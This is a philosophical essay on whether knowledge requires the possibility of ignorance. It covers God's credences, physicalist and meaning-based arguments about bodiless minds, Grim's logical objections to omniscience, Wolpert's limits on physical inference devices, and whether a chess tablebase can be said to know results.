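People are more confident in some of their beliefs than in others. Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence and measure it from 0 to 1, where 1 is certainty that something is true and 0 is certainty that it is false. Anna might have a credence of 0.95 that the bus leaves at 10:40 and a credence of almost 1 that 2 + 2 = 4. Jackson and Mooney believe they are the first to ask whether God has credences. They consider four main views. God might have only beliefs, both beliefs and credences, only credences, or neither. There are four versions of the view that God has both, which makes seven views in all:

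| View | God's states of mind | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Belief only | beliefs | does not explain how certain God is |
| Belief first | beliefs, some of which are credences because they are beliefs about probabilities | none that they think serious |
| Threshold | credences, which count as beliefs above some level short of 1 | God risks having a false belief |
| Certainty | credences, which count as beliefs at 1 | none that they think serious |
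| Dualism | beliefs and separate credences | the beliefs are either superfluous or at risk of being false |
| Credence only | credences | it is odd for God to represent things but have no beliefs |
| Knowledge only | neither | it is odd for God to represent nothing |

Jackson and Mooney's case against the threshold view depends on open theism, the view that God does not know what people will freely do. Such a God would be only as confident that Anna will catch tomorrow's last bus as the chances justify. Suppose that the chance is 0.999 and that any credence above 0.9 counts as a belief. Then God believes that she will catch it, with a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. If God had a thousand such beliefs about unconnected matters, the chance that at least one was false would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Jackson and Mooney conclude that a perfect being would not have beliefs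 of this kind. But if God foresees everything, all of God's credences are 1 or 0, so it makes no difference that the threshold is lower than 1.

Open theism also changes how the ignorance condition applies. If it is already true this morning that Anna will catch the last bus, and God does not know it until she gets on, then God has been ignorant of a truth that God later knows. This God meets the condition in the most straightforward way, by finding something out. (Some open theists say that there is no truth yet about what Anna will do, in which case God learns that she caught the bus without having been ignorant of any truth.)

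Jackson and Mooney's discussion of dualism contains another reason why a perfect mind might lack beliefs. Some philosophers think beliefs are shortcuts that let us treat a very probable claim as settled instead of tracking every small chance of error. For example, Anna plans her evening as though the bus will certainly leave at 10:40, because planning for every way it might not would be exhausting. A being that could reason effortlessly with exact probabilities would not need such shortcuts. This argument is about limited reasoning and does not assume that beliefs must be capable of being false. But it works only if beliefs are only shortcuts. Others think that believing something means taking a stand on whether it is true, and a being that is certain of it does that too.

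Jackson and Mooney prefer the belief-first and certainty views if God represents things at all, and they regard Alston's knowledge-only view as a serious alternative. On both of the views they prefer, God has beliefs that could not be false. They never treat this as an objection, though they do count the risk of a false belief against a view.

### Knowing what ignorance is like

A being that knows every fact about timetables might still not know how it feels to wait at a bus stop with no idea when the bus is coming. Selmer Bringsjord suggested in 1989 that there may be truths of this sort that God cannot know, and Downey (1993) reconstructs the reasoning in *On Omniscience*. There may be a true way to complete the sentence "Being ignorant is like ...", perhaps by pointing inwardly to one's own state and saying "this". If only someone who has been ignorant can know that truth, and God cannot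 be ignorant, then God does not know every truth. Sextus reasoned in the same way about suffering.

Bringsjord's remedy was to define omniscience as knowing every truth that one could possibly know. In Downey's clarified version, *S* is omniscient if and only if *K* ↔ (*p* ∧ ◇*K*) for every proposition *p*, where *K* again stands for "*S* knows that *p*". Under this definition, God would not have to know what ignorance is like, because God could not know it.

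Downey objects that the new definition still requires the impossible. An omniscient being could have always loved poetry, or could have never loved it. On Bringsjord's assumptions, each life would give the being knowledge of what that life is like. Each piece of knowledge is therefore possible for it, so the definition requires it to have both. But it cannot have both, since nobody can have always loved poetry and never loved it.

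Patrick Grim pointed out another odd result. Tomato juice cannot know anything, so it knows every truth it could possibly know and would count as omniscient. Downey replies that one can limit the definition to beings capable of consciousness. Defenders of the three-step argument likewise restrict ignorance to subjects capable of knowing, and both restrictions are meant to exclude things like juice and stones.

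Downey thinks it would be better to question the assumption that one must have been ignorant to know what ignorance is like. He compares this with a puzzle about omnipotence. Anna can build a wall too heavy for her to lift, but it seems that an all-powerful God cannot build a wall too heavy for God to lift. Yet the only power Anna uses is the power to build that wall, which God also has. She cannot lift it because she is weak. Similarly, when Anna knows what it is like to be ignorant, perhaps all she knows is that her point of view includes some things and leaves out others, and God can know that too.

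Rob Lovering defends the assumption at length. Lovering (2013), in *Does God know what it's like not to know?*, holds that omniscience should include knowing what experiences are like as well as knowing truths. Part of his reason is that we admire people who have led others more than people who have only studied leadership. He then argues:

1. An omniscient being is never ignorant of any truth, and always knows what such ignorance is like.
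2. Nobody knows what ignorance is like unless they are ignorant of something at some time.
3. If God knows what ignorance is like, God is ignorant at some time. If God does not know it, God's knowledge is incomplete. Either way, God is not omniscient.

Lovering's objection applies only to a being that has always been omniscient. A being that started out ignorant and later learned everything could remember its ignorance, and could then know both every truth and what ignorance is like. Such a being would also satisfy the ignorance condition.

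Lovering considers whether an all-knowing God might learn what ignorance is like by looking into an ignorant person's mind, borrowing that person's memories, or imagining it. He objects that the first two might show God only what ignorance is like for that person, and that a God who had always known everything would have no reason to trust what it imagined. Frise (2013), in *What God only knows*, answers that Lovering adequately supports neither the claim that omniscience includes knowing what ignorance is like nor the claim that God could not know this while also knowing every truth.

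One weakness is that ignorance often does not feel like anything in particular. Lovering describes a slight shift from harmony to disharmony when he notices that he does not know whether there is intelligent life on other planets, but that is how it feels to notice one's ignorance. When Anna confidently waits for the 11:10, unaware that the last bus has gone, she feels just as she would if she knew when her bus was coming. An all-knowing being could be familiar with that feeling. The feeling of not knowing can also occur without ignorance. Anna may struggle to recall an actor's name, feel that she doesn't know it, and then produce it a minute later. It seems that she knew it all along. So a person could learn what the feeling is like from a case in which they were not ignorant, though a being with every fact constantly in view would not have such lapses.

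Lovering also argues that God needs this knowledge to be good, because sympathy with ignorant people involves sharing their state of mind to some extent. Linda Zagzebski draws a very different conclusion from a similar idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that an omniscient God would grasp every conscious being's first-person point of view with perfect accuracy, through something like perfect empathy. If this required God to imagine experiences, Lovering's doubt about imagination would apply, since there may be experiences that nobody can imagine accurately without having had them. The doubt would not apply if God perceived Anna's state of mind directly, as Alston thinks God perceives everything else. God would then be aware of her puzzlement about the bus while knowing when it leaves.

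## Do knowing and believing depend on a finite body?

Alston and Hasker disagree about whether God has beliefs, but both are writing about a God who has a mind and no body. Many philosophers think that only physical things have minds. This suggests another way of connecting knowledge with ignorance:

1. Only physical things have mental states, such as knowing and believing.
2. Every physical thing that has mental states is finite.
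3. A finite thing can take in only some of the truths.
4. So whatever knows anything is also liable to ignorance.

This physicalist reading makes ignorance a consequence of what knowers are, not part of what "know" means. Every bus driver has a liver, but a child can understand "bus driver" without having heard of livers. Similarly, it could be true that everyone who knows anything is ignorant of something, although the meaning of "know" doesn't require it.

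The physicalist reading also has a simpler result for an all-knowing god. The original argument seemed to leave a being with every power except knowledge, which was hard to describe. If the physicalist reading is right, no such being exists. "God knows when the last bus leaves" then makes sense but is false, as a similar claim about a unicorn would be.

How much physicalism rules out depends on whether only physical things *do* have mental states or only physical things *could*. Meixner, in *Against Physicalism*, defines the doctrine as the thesis that every non-abstract individual is completely physical. Knowers such as Anna are not abstract, as numbers are, so if the thesis is true, they are all physical. But it might be true only because there happen to be no spirits, just as there may happen to be no green buses on Anna's route. Bailey (2023), in *You could be immaterial or not*, recommends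 suspicion of any strong claim that we must be material or that we must be immaterial. Someone can still argue that only physical things could have mental states, based on what mental words mean or what mental states are.

### Words and bodies

The philosopher Bede Rundle argues from the meanings of words in *Why There Is Something Rather Than Nothing* (2004), a book about whether God could explain why anything exists. According to Thomas Nagel's *Why Is There Anything?*, Rundle thinks theologians detach familiar words from the conditions in which people apply them, without supplying new ones. We can understand the idea of God moulding Adam out of clay, but Rundle thinks a god outside space and time could not do anything, because doing something takes time and involves physical causes.

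Rundle thinks mental words depend on bodies in a similar way, because the minds we can talk about are evident in what people do. For example, Anna's brother sees her look at the clock, grab her coat and run, and on that basis he says she believes the bus leaves at 10:40. An immaterial agent cannot grab a coat or run, so Rundle sees nothing that would give "believes" a sense when applied to it.

In a passage reproduced in *Bede Rundle on the Irreducible Qualities of Beliefs*, Rundle accepts that nobody could believe anything without a brain, but denies that beliefs are states of the brain. Beliefs can be obsessive or unfounded, he argues, and "nothing inside anyone's head answers to such descriptions". He does not think that everything is material, but according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Why There Is Something Rather Than Nothing*, he thinks mental things depend too much on the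 material world to exist without it.

The argument about unfounded beliefs is weak. Last year's timetable is out of date and consists of three grams of paper and ink, even though it sounds odd to call three grams of paper and ink out of date. Stephen Law makes a more general objection, close to Grice's, in Skeptic Ink's *Review of Bede Rundle's "Why there is Something rather than Nothing"* (2007). Some neuroscientists do describe events in the brain in the way Rundle says nobody can. They may be confused, but the fact that we don't usually talk that way isn't enough to show it.

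Nagel has a similar reservation about Rundle's use of ordinary language. He thinks Rundle's interpretations depend heavily on "conditions of assertability", meaning the conditions in which a speaker is in a position to make a statement. These can differ from the conditions in which the statement is true. For example, we understand the sentence "It was raining on this spot exactly a million years ago", though probably nobody will ever be in a position to assert it. Anna's running puts her brother in a position to say what she believes, but she could have the same belief while sitting still.

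Nagel points out that believers already admit to using words like "mind" and "create" of God by a very distant analogy, which Rundle dismisses as an illusion of meaning. This does not refute Rundle, and Nagel doesn't claim that it does. He leaves open whether such attempts make sense, and says only that we keep stretching words past their limits, "however inadequately", because we recognise how little we understand. His example is the question of why there is anything at all, which grips even people who find theological answers useless, though the question may still be confused.

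### Kenny's hymn

*God's Omnipresent Agency* (1984) quotes the Oxford philosopher Anthony Kenny, who wrote in 1979 that he knew of "no successful treatment" of the problems raised by a bodiless mind active throughout the universe. In *Is The Doctrine That God Is Spirit An Incoherent Concept?*, Kenadjian complains that Kenny's criticism is brief and leaves unclear why he finds the idea so problematic.

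In later work, *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, Kenny (2013) gives a reason based on a distinction between two kinds of evidence. A red sky at night is a *symptom* of good weather the next day, because people had to discover the connection. Sunshine the next day is a *criterion* of good weather, because anyone who understands what good weather is knows that sunshine counts towards it. Kenny thinks behaviour is a criterion for mental states. Singing "Adeste Fideles" from memory is a criterion for knowing it, although someone can know the hymn for years without singing it. If behaviour were only a symptom, he argues, for all we know the podium he is lecturing from might be in terrible pain and bearing it bravely.

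Kenny argues in *What I Believe* (2006) that words such as "know" and "believe" work within a web of links to bodily behaviour and social institutions. If we apply them to God, or to anything else outside the natural world, he says the web "comes to pieces" and we no longer know what we are saying. The passage is reproduced in *Anthony Kenny on the Mind of God*.

The philosopher Herman Philipse goes further in *God in the Age of Science?* (2012). He says that we can meaningfully apply psychological words only to things capable, in principle, of bodily behaviour that resembles ours. In passages quoted in *Is the notion of "God" coherent?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013), he explains why believers don't notice that they break this rule. "God loves me" seems to make sense because it has the same form as "John loves me", but replacing "John" with "God" removes the conditions that gave "loves" its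 meaning. Taliaferro, in *God in the Age of Science?*, contrasts Philipse with J. L. Mackie, an earlier atheist who thought belief in God implausible but not incoherent.

Kenny is probably right that behaviour is more than a symptom of knowing. If someone could not see what singing a hymn from memory had to do with knowing it, we would doubt that they understood the word "know". But it is less clear why the behaviour has to be bodily. The voice from the cloud does what we look for in someone who knows the timetable, especially if it also warns Anna when her bus is about to leave. Kenny would have to explain why this is not enough.

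Philipse's requirement is also easier to meet than he seems to intend. Christians believe that God once took a human body, and a god who can do that is able in principle to behave as people do, even while bodiless. Philipse could fairly reply that we cannot say whose body it was unless we already understand what it is for God to be someone. But this reply needs a second argument, about what makes a bodiless being one person rather than another, in addition to the argument about behaviour. Peels (2013), in *A Bodiless Spirit?*, rejects both arguments. He calls Philipse's account of psychological words untenable, and suggests that a spirit may remain the same one over time without anything further making it the same.

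As Peels also points out, not all religions take their gods to be bodiless. This limits how far any argument from meaning can support the physicalist reading. The arguments of Rundle, Kenny and Philipse are about having a body, not about the possibility of ignorance. The Greeks thought that Zeus had a body. If he also knew every truth, he would still satisfy all three philosophers, because we could see him frown and hear him answer. A bodiless ghost would not, even if it had forgotten nearly everything.

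### Losing a body gradually

The main target of Philipse's book is Richard Swinburne, who argues that the idea of a bodiless person is coherent. Swinburne (1993), in *The Coherence of Theism*, begins by asking what it is to have a body. He borrows five marks from Jonathan Harrison, which fit Anna's relation to her body much better than God's relation to the universe:

| Anna and her body | God and the universe, according to Swinburne |
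|---|---|
| She feels pain when something damages it | No disturbance in it causes God pain |
| She feels its inside, such as an empty stomach | God knows its state directly, but we cannot say whether by anything like feeling |
| She can move parts of it without first moving anything else | God can move any part of it in this way |
| She sees the world from where it is | God has no single viewpoint |
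| Alcohol in it muddles her thinking | Nothing in it affects God's thinking in this way |

Having a body is therefore a matter of degree. Swinburne accepts that God is embodied in the universe to a limited extent, but thinks that God could destroy the universe and continue to exist without it.

To show that such a being is conceivable, Swinburne asks readers to imagine changing into one. Alcohol and drugs gradually stop affecting you, and your thinking stays coherent whatever anyone does to your brain. You stop feeling pain. You can correctly answer questions about what is happening anywhere, even if people turn off the lights or lock things away. You can see from any point you choose, move any object directly, and make your voice heard wherever you like. Throughout, you continue to reason, hope and fear. Swinburne concludes that anyone can conceive of becoming a spirit that is present everywhere.

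He also replies to the argument that a bodiless being could have no wants or fears because it could not run away or reach for anything. People often want or fear things without showing it, perhaps because they hide it or can do nothing about it. A spirit can also express what it wants without a body, for example by holding the bus doors open if it wants Anna to catch the bus.

One weakness is that the person in Swinburne's story never quite loses their body, since they can still talk and wave their hands about. He could add a last stage in which the hands disappear, but his opponents say they cannot understand that stage. A critic in *Coherence of Theism* accepts that imagining a situation can show that a claim is coherent, but doubts that Swinburne's arguments of this kind always work, and uses this one as the example. O'Conaill (2022) argues that we can conceive of "ghosts", conscious beings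 without bodies, because we are free to stipulate what happens in a story, and that this freedom makes conceiving a poor guide to what is possible. Swinburne later argued that the idea is coherent because we understand each term that describes it. Reading Religion's *The Coherence of Theism* objects that terms we understand separately can still contradict each other when combined, as "round" and "square" do.

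Swinburne's story works better as a reply to Philipse than as a proof that spirits are possible. Readers can follow it and argue about it, which would be surprising if "thinks" and "hopes" lost their meaning as the body faded. But even if the story shows that knowing does not require a body, it leaves open whether knowing requires the possibility of ignorance. Swinburne says that you might hope to keep your new powers, or fear that people would dislike you. Nobody hopes for something they already know will happen, so in the story you are still ignorant of the future.

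### Brain states and causal roles

Other philosophers argue from what mental states are. In the 1950s U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart proposed that sensations are processes in the brain, just as lightning is an electrical discharge. David Armstrong and others extended this *identity theory* to beliefs. The theory is about what mental states are, not what the words for them mean; people talked sensibly about lightning for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was. If lightning is an electrical discharge, a flash without a discharge is not lightning, however similar it looks. If beliefs are brain states in the same way, a being without a brain has no beliefs, however well it answers questions.

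This rules out more than God. Hilary Putnam objected in the 1960s that an octopus and a mammal can both be hungry, although their brains are very different. He suggested that a state counts as a particular mental state because of what it does, not what it is made of, a view called *functionalism*. Anna's belief that the last bus leaves at 10:40 is whatever state in her arises from reading the timetable, makes her run at 10:35 if she wants to get home, and leads her to conclude at 10:45 that she will have to walk. A brain can contain such a state, and perhaps a silicon chip can too.

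Rundle sets functionalism aside. He writes that philosophers commonly characterise mental states by their causal role but also take them to be states of the brain, so the mind depends on the physical just as much. This is true of most functionalists, but the claim that only physical things fill these roles is not part of functionalism itself. Putnam remarked that a body and a soul together could fit the kind of description he gave, if there are souls. A functionalist who denies this needs a separate reason, such as the success of physics in explaining events without mentioning souls. Peels denies that scientific discoveries about minds and brains make a bodiless spirit improbable. It seems more reasonable to count them as some evidence that no such spirit exists, since brain damage can destroy abilities that a bodiless mind would need to have without a brain. But they are not evidence that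 a bodiless spirit is impossible.

Functionalism also sets no upper limit on knowledge. Ben could see both coins on the table and was always right about them. If his view came from looking at the coins and guided how he bet, it functioned as a belief, and it would have done so equally well if he could not have missed anything. For a functionalist, such states remain beliefs however many of them someone has.

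If a belief must have causes and effects within a mind, the theory rules out beliefs for Demea's simple and unchanging God. But like Cleanthes's complaint, this objection does not apply to an all-knowing god whose thoughts are distinct and change.

### Must a thinking thing be finite?

All the physical things that we know to have mental states are finite, but that may be only because we have not met any infinite ones. Spinoza thought that God is infinite, thinks, and is extended in space. A materialist who believed in an infinite universe could likewise wonder whether the whole universe thinks. Its parts could not all exchange signals, which is a reason to doubt that it does, but this reason comes from physics rather than from what thinking is.

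Matt McCormick has an argument that might fill the gap. It starts from Immanuel Kant's view that people can be aware of themselves only in contrast to things outside them. *McCormick's Argument Against Omnipresence* (2011) sets it out in seven steps, of which the main ones are these:

1. A being with a mind like ours can tell an object from its own representation of the object, and can apply concepts and make judgements.
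2. To do this, it must grasp the difference between itself and what is not itself.
3. A being that is present everywhere has nothing outside it, so for such a being nothing is not itself.
4. So a being that is present everywhere cannot grasp that difference, and has no mind.

The third step is the weak one, as *McCormick's Argument Against Omnipresence* argues. We can tell ourselves apart from things that are not outside us. Anna knows that she is not her idea of a fish, even though that idea isn't somewhere else in space. A being that is present everywhere could tell itself apart from a chair by noticing that the chair is in only one place. Kant himself made an exception for God, who he thought was not aware of things in space and time as we are. Maxwell (2012), in *Is Reformed Orthodoxy a Possible Exception to Matt McCormick's Critique*, explores another version of belief in God that may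 escape the argument.

Much also depends on what "present everywhere" means. McCormick takes it to mean occupying or being present in all places. Swinburne follows Aquinas, for whom God is everywhere because God directly acts on and knows about everything. If Anna could move a chair just by deciding to, and always knew where it was, the chair would not have to be part of her.

McCormick's argument is still relevant here because, unlike the arguments about bodily behaviour, it connects thinking with a limit. But it limits where a thinker can be, not what it can know. A being that filled all of space except one room would have something outside it, so it could distinguish itself from the room. The argument doesn't rule out that this being knows every truth, including those about the room.

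### From finite to ignorant

Suppose, then, that every knower is physical and finite. A finite knower can still, in a sense, know infinitely many truths by knowing a rule. Anna, for example, can say of any whole number someone names that the next one is larger. So the fact that there are infinitely many truths doesn't by itself show that every finite knower must be ignorant of some. Showing that requires looking at what physics and logic allow.

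Even if some truths always do escape, the ignorance condition does not follow. What follows is that for every knower there is some truth it does not know, whereas the condition is about each truth that it does know. In the symbols used before, finitude gives:

- For some *p*: *p* ∧ ¬*K*.

The ignorance condition requires:

- For every *p*: *K* → ◇(*p* ∧ ¬*K*).

A creature that is always ignorant of something may still be unable to be ignorant of a particular truth. Suppose its memory has room for only two truths, and its make-up guarantees that one of them is always that 1 + 1 = 2. The other can be the time of the first bus or the time of the last bus. The creature can never know both times, so it is always ignorant of something. It could have failed to know either time, so it meets the ignorance condition for whichever one it knows. But it could not have failed to know that 1 + 1 = 2. The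 condition therefore implies that it can know when the last bus leaves but not that 1 + 1 = 2, although it can answer both questions equally well.

A physicalist may object that no real creature is like this, because any part of a physical thing can break. A blow to the head could make Anna forget the simplest arithmetic. This is a better argument, but it depends on knowers being fragile, not on their being finite. It also doesn't apply to a creature whose knowledge of arithmetic is spread through its whole body, so that nothing could remove it without killing the creature. Such a creature would know that 1 + 1 = 2 for as long as it existed.

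The physicalist could count not existing as a way of failing to know. Any physical knower might never have existed, so it would then meet the condition that it could have failed to know what it knows. But a god that might not have existed would also meet this condition, even if it could not exist without knowing every truth.

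## Could any being or machine be beyond ignorance?

The argument about an all-knowing god also depends on its second step, that such a being could not have failed to know any truth. If no such being is possible, the argument applies to nothing, whatever "know" means. The American philosopher Patrick Grim thinks logic alone rules out omniscience, and calls the problems with it "as close to a knock-down argument as one ever gets".

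### A sentence that God cannot believe

Grim, in *Problems with Omniscience*, asks about a sentence of this kind:

- (G) God does not believe that (G) is true.

If (G) is true, God does not believe it, so there is a truth that God does not know. If (G) is false, God does believe it, and so believes something false. Either way, God is not omniscient. Alston could reply that God knows (G) without believing it, since he thinks God has no beliefs. But Grim could replace "believe" with "know" in (G). If the new sentence were false, God would know it, and nobody can know something false. So it would have to be true, and God would not know it.

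(G) is harmless if it names Anna instead of God. If she has never heard of the sentence, it is true and Ben can know it. If she thinks about it, she cannot believe it without making it false. So Ben can know a truth that Anna cannot, which matters only if someone claims that Anna knows everything.

The best reply compares (G) with the ancient liar paradox, "This sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it is false and false if it is true. If God believes all truths and nothing else, then "God does not believe that (G) is true" amounts to "(G) is not true", which is the liar again. Many philosophers think the liar sentence fails to state anything, and few conclude from it that nothing is true. If (G) also fails to state anything, God misses no truth by not believing it. A well-known difficulty with this solution is that if (G) is not true, then God does not believe it, which is what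 (G) seemed to state. But everyone who uses the word "true" has the same difficulty with the liar.

Another of Grim's arguments, drawn from work by David Kaplan and Richard Montague, assumes much less than omniscience. Suppose that whatever a being knows is true, that it knows this about itself, and that it knows whatever follows from what it knows. In arithmetic, we can construct a sentence *D* that is equivalent to "the being does not know that *D*". If the being knew *D*, then *D* would be true, and so it would not know *D*. Therefore it does not know *D*, which makes *D* true. But this reasoning uses only logic, arithmetic and something the being knows about itself, so the being can follow it and know *D*, which is a contradiction. A perfect reasoner who was ignorant of many everyday facts could also meet these assumptions, so the contradiction is as much a problem for perfect reasoning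 as for omniscience.

Grim also argues that there is no totality of truths for anyone to know. A set of three truths has eight subsets, and for each subset there is a further truth about whether it contains the first of the three, so there are at least eight truths about the set. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that every set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members. Every set of truths therefore leaves some truths out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Plantinga replied that similar reasoning shows there is no set of all propositions, and yet we understand the claim that every proposition is true or false. Perhaps a being can likewise know every truth even though the truths form no set.

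Grim answers that he can restate the argument without sets, because given any truths, there are more truths about some of them than there were to begin with. Some logicians avoid the liar paradox by sorting truths into levels and allowing "true" to apply only to lower levels. Grim replies similarly that if nothing can be said about truths on all levels, then nobody can know them all. These are good answers, but they make his own conclusion hard to state, because "No being knows every truth" is also a claim about every truth.

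Even if Grim is right, the truths that God does not know are peculiar ones. A being ignorant only of (G) might still be incapable of ignorance about when the last bus leaves. The ignorance condition applies to each truth separately, so it would still imply that this being does not know when the bus leaves.

### Knowing everything except who you are

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes two gods who live in the same world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows every true proposition about their world, including what the god on each mountain throws, but neither knows which god he is. Lewis suggests that this might be because they see every part of the world equally well, and so cannot tell where they are looking from.

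If one of the gods found out that he was the one on the tallest mountain, he would learn something, but not a new proposition, because he already knew them all. (Lewis takes a proposition to be a set of possible worlds.) Lewis concludes that some knowledge consists in correctly attributing a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain.

The example shows that knowing every proposition is not the same as knowing everything. It does not show that knowing everything is impossible, since a god could know every proposition and also know who he is. Grim uses a similar example, from John Perry, to argue that it is impossible. A shopper follows a trail of spilled sugar around a supermarket to find the person with the torn sack, then realises, "I am making a mess." This realisation explains why he stops and tidies up. Knowing that the man in the mirror was making a mess would not explain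 it unless he also knew that he was that man. Grim argues that nobody else can know what the shopper now knows, so nobody else can know everything.

Perry thinks the shopper has come to believe an old proposition in a new way, rather than learned a new one. Grim objects that the shopper has clearly learned something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another reply, from Edward Wierenga, which allows that the shopper learned something. "I am making a mess" is true from the shopper's perspective and false from most others. An omniscient being has to know what is true from every perspective, but it has to think "I am making a mess" only if it is making one itself. This reply is convincing, because a god who thought "I have missed the last bus" whenever Anna missed it would be wrong, and lacking a false thought is not ignorance.

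### Beings that hide

Robert Bass argues that an omniscient being would have to know that it was omniscient, and that no being could know this. He imagines "hiders", which can conceal their existence perfectly from everyone else, and an otherwise ordinary person called Todd, who supposedly knows every truth. If a hider is hiding, Todd does not know about it. If there are no hiders but there could have been, Todd may believe there are none, but he would believe the same if he were wrong. Bass thinks Todd would then be right only by luck, which is not knowledge. So to be omniscient, Todd would have to know that hiders are impossible.

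Todd cannot rule out hiders by appealing to his omniscience, because that is what he is trying to establish. Even with a proof that some omniscient being exists, he would still need a reason to think he was that being. Bass thinks God would have the same problem. A being that has never failed at anything may be all-powerful, but it may also have had help from a hider or never tried anything too difficult.

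Bass admits that hiders may be impossible even if no formal proof can show it. The best reply to him starts from his own claim that knowing requires not being right by luck. If a god is omniscient by nature, it could not have been wrong about hiders or about its own omniscience, so it is not right by luck, even if it has no argument that would convince a sceptic. To reject this reply, Bass would have to say that knowing requires being able to distinguish one's situation from any other that would seem the same. Yet he allows that someone can know it is raining without being able to rule out a film studio's special-effects team. He treats hiders differently because, if they are possible, nobody could know that there are none. But anyone who believes in a necessarily omniscient god already denies that hiders are possible.

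### Not knowing without being ignorant

Duncan Pritchard (2021) defends omniscience in a different way by arguing that people can lack knowledge without being ignorant. Suppose a parent finds a child's diary and decides it would be wrong to read it. Pritchard thinks the parent does not know what is in the diary but is not ignorant of it. He says the same of someone who has never counted the spoons in the neighbourhood because it would be a waste of time. In his view, ignorance involves an intellectual failing, such as a lack of curiosity. He therefore suggests that God could choose not to know what people will do, so as to leave them free, without being ignorant of anything.

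Pritchard is right that calling someone ignorant is usually a criticism, but saying that someone is ignorant *of* something often isn't. If the drivers announced a strike a minute ago, Anna, waiting at the stop, may be ignorant of it through no fault of her own. Pritchard's proposal also wouldn't satisfy Grim, who insists that an omniscient being knows literally everything.

The proposal does affect the second step of the argument. A god that can decline to know whether Anna will catch the bus could have failed to know it, and so meets the ignorance condition as it stands, whether or not we would have called this failure ignorance. Pritchard admits that it is hard to see how God could decline to know something, since God does not have to find things out and seems unable to forget them.

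### Devices inside the universe

Physical knowers have further limits. Light takes about eight minutes to reach us from the sun, so nobody on earth can yet have seen what happened there five minutes ago. Memory is limited too. A memory of *n* bits can be in only 2ⁿ different states, so ten bits are enough to record how ten coins have landed, but not eleven. (A shorter record is possible if the coins follow a pattern.)

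Engineers can add memory, but David Wolpert proved in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) that there is a limit no improvement can remove. He noticed that in observing, predicting and remembering, someone sets up a device to answer a question, and the device reaches an answer. Both the setup and the answer are events in the universe that the question is about.

To state the theorem, let *U* be the set of all possible histories of the universe, and *u* any one of them. Then:

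- *X*(*u*) is how the device is set up in that history, including which question it has to answer.
- *Y*(*u*) is its answer, which is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Each answer occurs in at least one history.
- Γ(*u*) is whatever the question is about, such as when the last bus leaves. It has at least two possible values.

The device *infers* Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup *x* such that in every history where *X*(*u*) = *x*, the device answers "yes" exactly when Γ(*u*) = γ. For example, a device infers when the last bus leaves if, for each possible time, Anna can set it up so that it always correctly answers "Does the bus leave then?"

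The theorem is that for every device there is some Γ that it does not infer. To prove it, let Γ be the device's own answer, *Y*. Because *Y* can be −1 ("no"), inferring *Y* would require a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your answer 'no'?" In every history with that setup, *Y*(*u*) would have to be 1 exactly when *Y*(*u*) was −1, which is impossible. If the device answers "yes", it is wrong because its answer is not "no". If it answers "no", it is wrong because its answer *is* "no".

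The proof assumes nothing about the laws of physics. Wolpert (2017) points out in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* that it applies even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, and even to a computer of unlimited power. Loading the correct answer into the device beforehand would not help.

The argument also works with a question about the state of the world, which may seem less like a trick than a question about the device's own answer. Suppose that the universe is deterministic, and that at ten o'clock the device is asked a question it will answer at eleven. The question is whether the universe at noon will be in a state other than those that could follow a "yes" answer. If the device answers "yes", the universe will be in one of the states that could follow "yes", so the answer is wrong. If it answers "no", the universe will be in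 some other state, so that answer is wrong too. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the present completely and could predict the whole future. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was, in a limited sense, wrong.

A second device may be able to predict what the first one will answer. But Wolpert also proved that no two devices can infer each other if the setup of one never limits how the other can be set up. Suppose someone asks Ben whether Anna is answering "yes", and asks Anna whether Ben is answering "no". Ben is right only if they give the same answer, and Anna is right only if they give different answers, so they cannot both be right.

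The theorems limit what a device can answer, and an answer can be either what the device says or what it believes. If Anna may say only "yes" or "no", and someone asks whether she will say "no", she can't reply correctly, though she may still know that she is about to say "no". A limit on what she can say therefore need not limit what she can know. But if her answer is what she believes, she is in the same position as she was with Grim's sentence.

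Like Grim's argument, the theorem shows only that for each device there is something it cannot infer. Wolpert also proved that for any single Γ there is a device that infers it, although this does not mean anyone can build one. So these theorems do not rule out a machine that is always right about a narrow subject.

### A complete table of chess endings

People have already built something close to such a machine for chess. Computers can calculate the result of every position with few pieces left, assuming best play by both sides, and store the results in a table. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Syzygy Bases*, a free set of tables for seven pieces, counting the two kings, has existed since August 2018. Bojun Guo generated it with Ronald de Man's software.

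In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, published on the chess website Lichess, revoof reported that the work took five months. There are 423,836,835,667,331 legal positions with seven pieces, and the tables take up 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position. If wins, draws and losses were equally common and followed no pattern, recording them would take about 1.58 bits per position (log₂ 3). The tables need far less because the results follow patterns and so can be compressed.

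The calculation runs backwards from the end of the game. Leaving aside captures, promotions and the rule that limits how long players can go on without progress, it works like this:

1. Mark every position in which the player to move is in checkmate as lost.
2. Mark a position as won if the player to move has a move to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if the player to move has legal moves but all of them lead to positions that are won for the opponent.
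4. Repeat the second and third steps until they add nothing new. Every remaining position is a draw.

A capture leaves fewer pieces on the board, so the programmers have to complete the tables for fewer pieces first. A pawn that reaches the far side becomes another piece, so they also have to do endings with fewer pawns first.

Storage soon becomes a problem. According to Lichess' *Op1*, there are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions with eight pieces, around ninety times as many as with seven. A table covering just 1.3 per cent of them takes up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes), and a full set is "not on the horizon". Even the partial table contains results that the best players missed. In a famous 1984 game between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, only one move on the 66th turn would have drawn. This took about thirty years to establish convincingly, but the table confirms it immediately.

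Suppose the seven-piece table contains no mistakes. Anyone who looks up a position in it will get the right result (it does not cover positions where castling is still possible). Does the table know which positions are won?

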